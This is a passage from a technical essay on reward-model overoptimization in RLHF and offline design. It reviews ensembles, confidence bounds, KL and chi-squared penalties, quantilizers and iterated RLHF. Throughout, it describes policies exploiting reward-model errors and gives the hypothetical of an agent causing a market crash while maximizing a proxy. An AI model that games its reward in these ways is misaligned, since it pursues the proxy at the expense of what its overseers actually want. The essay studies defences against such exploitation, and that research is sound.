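The $4x - x^2$ example shows how this can happen. Suppose five people each take 100 measurements between 0 and 1, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and each fits a straight line. At $x = 5$, their predictions average about 15.2, with a standard deviation of only about 0.8. The lowest is typically about 14.3, but the true value is −5. If they fit quadratics instead, their predictions vary far more, as in the earlier example, and the disagreement is an effective warning. Disagreement within an ensemble can show that the data leave a model's parameters uncertain, but not that all the members have the same wrong form.

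### Two analyses from 2026

Coste and colleagues proposed their rules as practical heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula. They replace a response's score with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$ but has to pay $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between them. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

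$$r_{\text{eff}} = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford any change, and the result is the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, changes are almost free, and the result is the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes

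$$r_{\text{eff}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

For response B, $\beta = 1$ gives an effective reward of 1.68, close to the 1.65 from the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives 0.66, but the variance penalty gives −6.0, far below any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance penalty is too pessimistic at small $\beta$, but still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, where finer features of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five members, even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

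They set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF to avoid tuning $\lambda$ separately, though they note that the two weights have different purposes and need not be equal. With the weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50 and response B would score −82.5. Developers would probably still have to tune the penalty.

The same paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. In a Bayesian calculation without an adversary, the uncertainty term changes sign and raises the effective reward to $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The reason to subtract the term instead is that optimization selects for overrated responses.

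For response C, the five scores give a distribution with all its probability at 3.0, so the effective reward is 3.0 for every $\beta$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens in such cases as the ensemble grows. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from all the models that the training process could produce. Let $R_n$ be the mean of $n$ such models and $\bar r$ the average over all possible ones. Write $\pi_r$ for the policy that maximizes a reward $r$ under a fixed KL penalty, and $r^*$ for the true reward. Then

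$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R_n}}[r^*] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\bar r}}[r^*] \qquad \text{at a rate of } 1/\sqrt n.$$

If the training process is right on average, so that $\bar r = r^*$, a large ensemble leads to the best policy available under that penalty. If the models share a bias, the ensemble leads to the best policy for the biased reward. In either case, quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the remaining difference but doesn't reduce the bias.

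The theorem covers only the mean. For rewards between −3 and 3 and a KL weight of 0.1, its constant can be as large as about $10^{27}$, so the result doesn't help developers decide how many models to train. The theorem does explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles improved the results but still rewarded lists.

### Coverage and lower confidence bounds

An ensemble's disagreement may be smaller than its error. Statistical theory can give lower estimates that are correct with a known probability, but it needs stronger assumptions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains the idea with a choice between actions that appear different numbers of times in the dataset.

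Suppose a dataset contains one good action 100 times and twenty worthless actions once each. The good action has a true reward of 1, the worthless ones have a true reward of 0, and every recorded reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action then has a standard error of 0.1, and the others have standard errors of 1. The highest estimate among the worthless actions is 1.87 on average, so choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a worthless one about 97% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse, made worse by uneven data, and Jin and colleagues call it a *spurious correlation* between the choice and the errors.

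A *lower confidence bound* subtracts an allowance $\Gamma(a)$ from each estimate $\hat\mu(a)$. If the allowance is three standard errors, the good action scores about 0.7 and the best of the worthless actions typically scores about −1.1, so the good action now ranks first almost every time.

If no estimate is off by more than its allowance, the chosen action $\hat a$ and the best action $a^*$ satisfy

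$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The loss is at most twice the allowance for the best action, or 0.6 in this example. This bound depends mainly on how well the dataset covers the best action. The twenty poorly recorded actions don't appear in it, and adding more worthless actions would change it only by requiring slightly larger allowances.

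Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with $H$ steps. Their method works backwards from the last step and subtracts an allowance $\Gamma_h$ from the estimated value at each one. If the allowances are valid for all states and actions with probability at least $1-\xi$, then with that probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. Much earlier theory assumed that the dataset covered every relevant state and action well, which is rarely true. This bound holds without that assumption, but it becomes large if the data don't cover what the best policy does.

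Jin and colleagues compute valid allowances by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. If the data cover the best policy well enough, the bound halves when the number of recorded trajectories quadruples. They also prove that no other method can have a much better worst case in this setting, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

Pessimism therefore can't make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained the four-legged robot on recordings of random behaviour, it earned a total reward of 1,001, compared with 3,663 when they used the same amount of data from a partly trained policy.

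Jin and colleagues point out that online learners often add the same allowance to their estimates to encourage exploration. Offline learners subtract it, because for them uncertainty is only a risk.

### Lower confidence bounds from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, carry this guarantee over to RLHF. They assume that the true reward is $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on $n$ comparisons gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. Around it, they construct a *confidence set* of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. A policy's lower estimate is its average reward under the least favourable weights in this set:

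$$J_{\text{low}}(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; c_n\,\sqrt{(\phi_\pi - v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features under the policy, and $c_n$ sets the size of the confidence set, which shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the two responses in each comparison differed in each feature. The method needs a reference vector $v$, such as the most common features in the data, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

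Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and raters mostly saw pairs of similar length. If the average squared difference in length is a hundredth of that in accuracy, and the two are unrelated, then moving one unit from the reference point in length incurs ten times the penalty of moving one unit in accuracy. If the two responses always had the same length, the comparisons would contain no information about the weight on length. Coverage in RLHF thus depends on which differences the raters saw, not just which responses.

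Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest lower estimate falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

$$c_n\,\sqrt{(\phi_{\pi^*} - v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi_{\pi^*} - v)}.$$

As in Jin and colleagues' result, only the data's coverage of the best policy matters. They also construct a problem with four responses in which maximizing the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$ is. With the lower estimate, the loss in that problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Bradley-Terry training is especially prone to overrating rare responses. If a response appears in one comparison and wins it by luck, the training loss keeps falling as the response's score rises, so only a limit on the weights stops the score from rising further.

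One advantage of the confidence set over an ensemble's minimum is that it applies one set of weights to the whole policy, while the minimum can come from a different model for each response. The average of these minimums can therefore be lower than the policy's average score under any single model in the ensemble. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's answers to two prompts at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 1 and 3. Both models give the policy an average of 2, but the average of the minimums is 1.

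The guarantee depends on the true reward being linear in the known features. If the features omit something people care about, every weight vector in the confidence set can overrate the same response, as the five straight lines do at $x = 5$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward to lower, so the pessimism has to go into the policy's training objective. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. A pessimistic objective would also include the lowest reward for such a response that fits the comparisons, so training would not favor raising its probability. Hahami and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gupta and colleagues on pessimistic objectives for training policies on preferences.

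Zhu and colleagues' method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, because the least favourable weights are hard to find. They suggest approximations such as conservative Q-learning. They also interpret the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as another form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy within the region the data covers.

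## Keeping the search close to the data

Conservative training and lower estimates both change the score that the optimizer maximizes. Designers can instead leave the score alone and keep the search close to familiar candidates, which requires a description of what those candidates look like. In design, this is usually a *generative model*, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. In RLHF, the reference policy already serves this purpose.

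### Conditioning a model of the data on high scores

In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten ask which sequences are both similar to the data and likely to score well. They train a generative model $p(x)$ on the recorded sequences. They also train a predictor that gives each sequence a probability $P(S\mid x)$ of reaching a target $S$, such as brightness above some threshold. Bayes' rule combines the two:

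$$p(x\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid x)\,p(x)}{P(S)}.$$

Suppose one sequence has a probability of $10^{-3}$ under the generative model and a 10% predicted chance of reaching the target, while another has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and a 99% predicted chance. The first sequence is then about 100,000 times as probable as the second under $p(x\mid S)$.

Almost no sequence drawn from $p(x)$ reaches an ambitious target, so sampling from this distribution directly would take far too long. The method approaches the target in rounds instead, using a second generative model $q(x)$ that starts as a copy of $p(x)$. In each round, the program

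1. draws sequences from $q$;
2. sets a temporary target $S_t$ at a chosen percentile of their predicted values;
3. gives each sequence the weight $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,P(S_t\mid x)$;
4. retrains $q$ on the weighted sequences.

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ keeps the search close to the data. If $q$ now produces a sequence 1,000 times as often as $p$ does, the ratio divides that sequence's weight by 1,000. Without the ratio, drift away from the data would accumulate from round to round.

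The protein comparison described earlier is a fairly clean test of the restriction because it included a version of the method without $p(x)$. That version was one of the three that went astray, while the full method reached the highest brightness of all eight. The predictors included ensembles of 5 and 20 networks, so uncertainty estimates were evidently not enough to protect a search that had no model of the data.

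### Predicting designs from scores

Kumar and Levine's *model inversion network* $g(y,z)$ reverses the usual direction of prediction by taking a desired score $y$ and a random vector $z$ and returning a design $x$. The random vector is necessary because many designs can have the same score. Kim and colleagues relate this approach to adaptive sampling through Bayes' rule, $p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. An inversion network learns $p(x\mid y)$ directly, while adaptive sampling combines separate models of $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$.

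An ordinary surrogate model may have thousands of inputs, which gives an optimizer many ways to exploit the model's errors. With an inversion network, the optimizer searches over only a score and a fairly short random vector, and the network turns them into a design that resembles its training data.

The designer still has to decide what score to request. Requesting the best recorded score may bring no improvement, and requesting an absurdly high one takes the network outside its own training. Kumar and Levine therefore train an ordinary surrogate $\hat f$ separately and solve

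$$\max_{y,z}\ \hat f\big(g(y,z)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|y-\hat f(g(y,z))\big|\le\epsilon_1,\quad \log p_0(z)>\epsilon_2.$$

If the designer requests a score of 10 and the surrogate predicts 4 for the resulting design, the program rejects the request. The other constraint limits $z$ to values that are common under its distribution $p_0$.

Training gives more weight to designs with high scores, because the network doesn't need to be good at producing bad ones. Training only on the best designs would leave too few examples, so the weight also includes a factor $N/(N+K)$, where $N$ is the number of recorded designs with roughly the same score and $K$ is a constant. With $K=10$, the factor is 0.09 for a score with one recorded design and 0.9 for a score with 90.

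Agreement between the two networks is reassuring only if they extrapolate differently. In the $4x-x^2$ example, the fitted line predicts 15.17 at $x=5$. An inverse map that extrapolated along the same line would return $x=5$ for a target of 15.17, so the two would agree exactly even though the true value at $x=5$ is −5.

### When valid designs are hard to model

Both methods depend on the quality of their generative models. Trabucco and colleagues argue that modelling the whole space of valid designs can be extremely hard, and that such models often need separate tuning for each problem. Their clearest evidence comes from Hopper Controller, where each design consists of 5,126 numbers and the dataset has only 3,200 designs. On this task, the best of 128 proposals from adaptive sampling scored 0.141, compared with 1.0 for the best recorded design.

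Plain gradient ascent scored 1.035. It edits the best recorded designs, so it starts from something that works. Adaptive sampling draws its proposals from a generative model, and if that model is poor, the proposals can be worse than the designs already in the data.

The same comparison supports the argument less on other tasks. On Ant Morphology, where plain ascent made good designs worse, adaptive sampling scored the 0.876 mentioned earlier. On D'Kitty it scored 0.892, slightly above the data. But across all seven tasks, adaptive sampling averaged 0.699 and inversion networks 0.745, no better than plain ascent at 0.750.

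### The solution of the KL-penalized objective

RLHF developers avoid much of this difficulty, because a reference policy can both write plausible responses and compute the probability of any given one. The usual KL penalty uses those probabilities to limit the search. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

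Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Now define $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, whose formula is the starting point for DPO. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward and then rescaled. The target distribution in adaptive sampling has the same form, with $P(S\mid x)$ in place of the exponential.

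Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The penalty weight decides how much B's extra point is worth:

| $\beta$ | Factor by which B's odds rise | Share of A | Share of B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 6% | 94% | 1.96 |

Every response keeps some probability, but with a weak penalty a small lead in score can outweigh a large difference in familiarity.

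### Distance from the reference policy is not uncertainty

This solution does not depend on how well the comparisons support the reward model's scores. B gets the same share whether raters compared it with other responses thousands of times or never saw it.

If the reference policy generated the responses that raters compared, its rare responses appear in few comparisons, so there is less evidence about their reward. KL divergence grows too slowly with rarity to reflect this. For a policy that always gives one particular response, the divergence is 4.6 nats if the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it gives it once in a million times. The second divergence is only three times as large, but the rarer response appears in 10,000 times fewer comparisons, so an estimate of its reward has a standard error about 100 times as large.

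This may be why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. Xu and colleagues showed that the penalty can also be too strict by training a policy that was distant but still successful.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty that grows with the reward model's likely error. It is based on the average probability ratio

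$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The *chi-squared divergence* is $(C-1)/2$, so penalizing either quantity has the same effect. For a policy that always gives one response, $C$ is 100 if the reference policy gives that response with probability 1%, and a million if the probability is one in a million. Between these two cases, the square root of $C$ rises from 10 to 1,000, a hundredfold increase that matches the increase in standard error.

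The match is no accident. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response and $\varepsilon$ its root mean square under the reference policy. (Huang and colleagues work with errors in the difference between two rewards, since comparisons reveal nothing else.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average error under any other policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e(y)|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right]\le\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon.$$

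If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=100$, the average error is at most 1. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta C$ from the predicted reward leaves a possible overestimate of at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon-\beta C\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the policy, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the penalized reward exceeds the true reward by at most 0.05, however far the policy moves. The penalized reward is therefore a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a small constant, as the pessimism argument requires. A KL penalty gives no such limit. In the heavy-tailed example, 1% of the policy's responses are ones that the reference policy gives once in a billion draws. The policy's KL divergence is 0.15 nats, but its $C$ is 100,000.

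Huang and colleagues use this to bound the shortfall of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ relative to any other policy $\pi'$. Apart from constant factors,

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C(\pi')}\,\varepsilon+\beta\,C(\pi')+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Training is too conservative to match $\pi'$ if $\beta$ is too large, and it can overoptimize if $\beta$ is too small. With the best $\beta$, the bound scales as $\sqrt{C(\pi')/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so $\pi'$ is the only policy that the data must cover well. Comparable bounds for DPO depend on coverage of every policy that training could produce.

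χPO is a small change to DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and it clips extreme values. This corresponds to penalizing both the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared penalty supplies the pessimism. The KL penalty is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that lets DPO work without a separate reward model.

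If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of $1+R/\beta$. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the example of responses A and B, B's share under the combined penalty is 15% at $\beta=1$ and 39% at $\beta=0.2$, compared with 23% and 94% under KL alone.

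Huang and colleagues constructed a case that shows how the KL penalty and the combined penalty differ when data are missing. The reference policy gives an answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time, and one of these is worth 1 and the other nothing. A dataset of 100 comparisons contains neither rare answer about 13% of the time, so training may well assign the value of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with $\beta=0.1$ gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, and its answers are worth 0.20 on average, less than the reference policy's 0.26. Under the combined penalty, the policy gives that answer 3% of the time and averages 0.47.

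The KL-penalized policy also becomes less likely to give either of the answers that raters saw. Huang and colleagues connect this with reports that DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. A KL weight of 0.2 would have raised the average reward to 0.42, so this simple case doesn't show that every KL penalty fails. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that no weight is good enough. A popular fix, adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards imitating the reference policy, also fails on this construction.

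They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, a weight of 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. The advantage of χPO is that it tolerates bad settings. This advantage comes partly from a stronger penalty, since the same $\beta$ kept χPO much closer to the reference policy. The experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal distances from that policy.

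The theory has limits. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody has found yet, and the full bound is very loose because it contains a factor of $e^{2R}$. The theory also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but people's choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can take such forms, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the best policy.

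### Quantilizers

Alignment researchers considered directly limiting the probability ratio before RLHF was common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worried about agents whose stated goal omits something their operators care about (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). For example, an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings might cause a crash. Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a maximizer.

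A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, such as the top 1%, in proportion to their base probabilities. Within that fraction, common actions therefore remain more likely than rare ones.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any harm $c(a)\ge 0$ that the score leaves out,

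$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)].$$

If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ takes a catastrophic action at most one time in 10,000, however large the proxy's errors are. In the heavy-tailed example, it could raise the share of the once-in-a-billion responses to at most one in ten million, not to 1%.

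Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because drawing $n$ responses can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Both methods can still overoptimize. If 1% of ordinary actions are frauds that the proxy ranks above everything else, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ selects only frauds. A safe $q$ therefore depends on how common the proxy's worst errors are in the base distribution, which the designer may not know. A larger $q$ is safer but gives up more of the gain from optimizing.

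### Combining both kinds of protection

A designer may have a large collection of valid designs but measurements for only some of them. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, use the two sources for separate purposes. They start with a *diffusion model*, a generative model that turns random noise into a design by removing a little noise at each step. They then fine-tune it to maximize

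$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r(x)-\hat g(x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original diffusion model's distribution, $\hat r$ is a reward model trained on the measured designs, and $\hat g$ estimates how wrong each prediction could be. By the derivation above, the solution is proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{(\hat r(x)-\hat g(x))/\alpha}$. Uehara and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with a KL penalty at every denoising step produces this distribution if the model is flexible enough.

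Suppose two DNA sequences are equally natural. The reward model predicts 0.9 for one, with a possible error of 0.5, and 0.7 for the other, with a possible error of 0.1. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no allowance for error, the solution makes the first sequence 7.4 times as likely as the second. Subtracting $\hat g$ changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, so the sequence with the smaller error becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other. The KL penalty can't make this correction because the sequences are equally natural. But $\hat g$ is a poor guide to whether a sequence is natural, since the reward model learned nothing from the larger collection.

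The guarantee resembles those for lower confidence bounds. If $\hat g$ is a valid limit on the error for all valid designs, the trained model falls short of any other distribution $\pi$ by at most

$$2\sqrt{C_\pi}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\hat g(x)^2\big]},$$

with quality measured as true reward minus the KL penalty. The factor $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio between a design's probability under $\pi$ and its probability in the measured data. For $C_\pi=4$ and a typical $\hat g$ of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

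Uehara and colleagues tested the method on about 700,000 DNA sequences that regulate genes and 300,000 RNA sequences that affect protein production. They withheld the top 5% of the DNA and the top 40% of the RNA sequences from the training data, and scored proposals with a network trained on separate measurements. One version of the conservative reward computed $\hat g$ from the reward model's internal features, and the other took the lowest prediction of several models trained on resampled data. Both produced better sequences than ordinary fine-tuning with the same $\alpha$.

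In a test on images, an automatic aesthetic scorer gave high scores to nearly identical pictures regardless of the prompt, so the team gave zero to any picture that lacked the requested object. Without the conservative reward, the learned score rose quickly, but the pictures moved away from what the original model would produce. The team chose the penalty strengths and training times using a limited number of queries to the true score, which are not available in a strictly offline setting.

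### Can a tight limit make later training worse?

Developers often train a policy offline and then continue training it against a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a stricter limit in the offline stage led to more exploitation afterwards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty weights, then optimized each version against an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The true objective was the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

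They divided the reward and the accuracy by their own starting values and called the difference between the two ratios the "Goodhart gap". Their damage measure adds up the gap over training but counts only the periods when it is positive:

| DPO penalty weight | Damage measure | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

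Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strict penalty leaves the policy producing less varied answers in a region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. They recommend a moderate weight, which they estimate at about 1.08 by fitting a curve to the three points. They acknowledge that a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit any three such points exactly. Three unrelated numbers would also come out in increasing order by chance one time in six.

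The measurements also give little support to the explanation. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, was nearly identical in the three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. Answers from the strictest version were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. The paper's theory predicts that entropy falls as the penalty gets stricter, but the proof in its appendix gives the opposite sign. Neither direction holds in general. In the example of responses A and B, entropy rises from 0.22 at $\beta=0.2$ to 0.54 at $\beta=1$, but is 0.33 for the reference policy.

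The damage measure is a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than reward relative to their starting values. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy recorded as zero would produce a figure of that size, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about 0.0000001. Almost any correct answer would make the gap very negative, and the damage measure would count that period as harmless. The weakest penalty could therefore have the lowest damage score for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

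The penalty weight also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training. The later penalty measured distance from each version's own DPO checkpoint, not from the original model. An offline limit of this kind restricts only where the second stage begins.

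## How the RLHF problem differs from the design problem

Kim and colleagues suggest that the conservative methods developed for offline design could also make language model training safer, since reward models are uncertain and open to exploitation too. This assumes that the two fields face the same problem, which rests on four premises:

1. The dataset is fixed.
2. The learned model is accurate on that dataset.
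3. The optimizer moves to candidates unlike the dataset, where the model is less accurate.
4. The true objective stays the same, and the labels measure it.

Protein design from past measurements meets all four conditions fairly well. RLHF departs from each to some extent, but only some of these departures affect whether the methods apply to RLHF.

### Buying new labels

When a policy's responses have drifted from the reward model's training data, developers can pay raters to compare the latest ones. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which developers train a reward model on the comparisons, update the policy against it, and sample new pairs of responses from the updated policy for people to compare. It names Claude and the Llama models as systems built this way. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, RLHF in production is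 rarely a single pass.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this should help. Suppose developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$. The total is

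$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round would give. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, where a single round gains at most 1.36, four rounds over the same total distance would gain 3.24. If each of the four rounds went as far as its own peak, the total would be 5.4.

The extra rounds don't change the $\alpha$ term, so they don't recover the loss from selecting on noise. The formula also can't hold for very many rounds. For a fixed $d$, it predicts that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which is an artefact of its infinite slope at the starting point. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not determine.

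Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold score even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

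Fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons did much better than the first-round model, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But the room for improvement may have been unusually large, because the first reward model was trained on about half as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to beat chance.

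New labels did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting from the reference policy each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied during long optimization, which limited what further training could do. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, which was the least successful approach here. The experiment does not directly test the formula, but it gives little reason to expect gains that keep growing with $k$.

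The prospect of new labels also changes what a developer should do about uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online method that chooses the reward model in round $t$ by minimizing

$$\ell(r, \mathcal D_t) - \alpha\,J^*(r),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on all the comparisons so far and $J^*(r)$ is the value that the best policy would have if $r$ were correct. Here $\alpha$ is just a weight. Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, the method prefers the most optimistic one. If that model overrates some response, the policy produces it and the raters' comparisons correct the mistake, whereas a pessimistic reward model would have steered the policy away from it. Ordinary online RLHF lies between the two, since it finds new responses only through the policy's own randomness.

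The first difference weakens the case for conservative methods, but mainly in the early rounds. Within a round, the policy takes thousands of steps against a frozen reward model, which is an offline problem. After the last round, no later round can correct its errors before the policy reaches users. Designers are often in a similar position. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, point out that even designers who can run several rounds of experiments eventually run out of resources and must choose based on the data they have. Kim and colleagues recommend seeking out uncertain candidates while measurements are still possible, then optimizing conservatively for the final choice.

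### Reweighting old labels

Researchers in both fields have also tried to keep the learned model up to date without any new labels. Fannjiang and Listgarten's method, *autofocusing*, retrains the surrogate model as the search proceeds and gives more weight to old measurements that resemble the current candidates. If $p_0$ is the distribution of the recorded designs and $p_t$ is the distribution the search is now sampling from, measurement $i$ gets the weight

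$$w_i = \frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}.$$

This is *importance weighting*, a standard statistical correction for training on one distribution and predicting on another. It helps when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the model can then be less accurate in regions the search has left.

In the $4x - x^2$ example, if the search has moved to the right and only the measurements between 0.5 and 1 still count, the refitted line is about $0.54 + 2.5x$ instead of $0.17 + 3x$. At $x = 2$ it predicts 5.5 instead of 6.2, which is closer to the true value of 4. But even with all the weight next to $x = 1$, the slope would fall only to 2, and the line would still miss the downturn.

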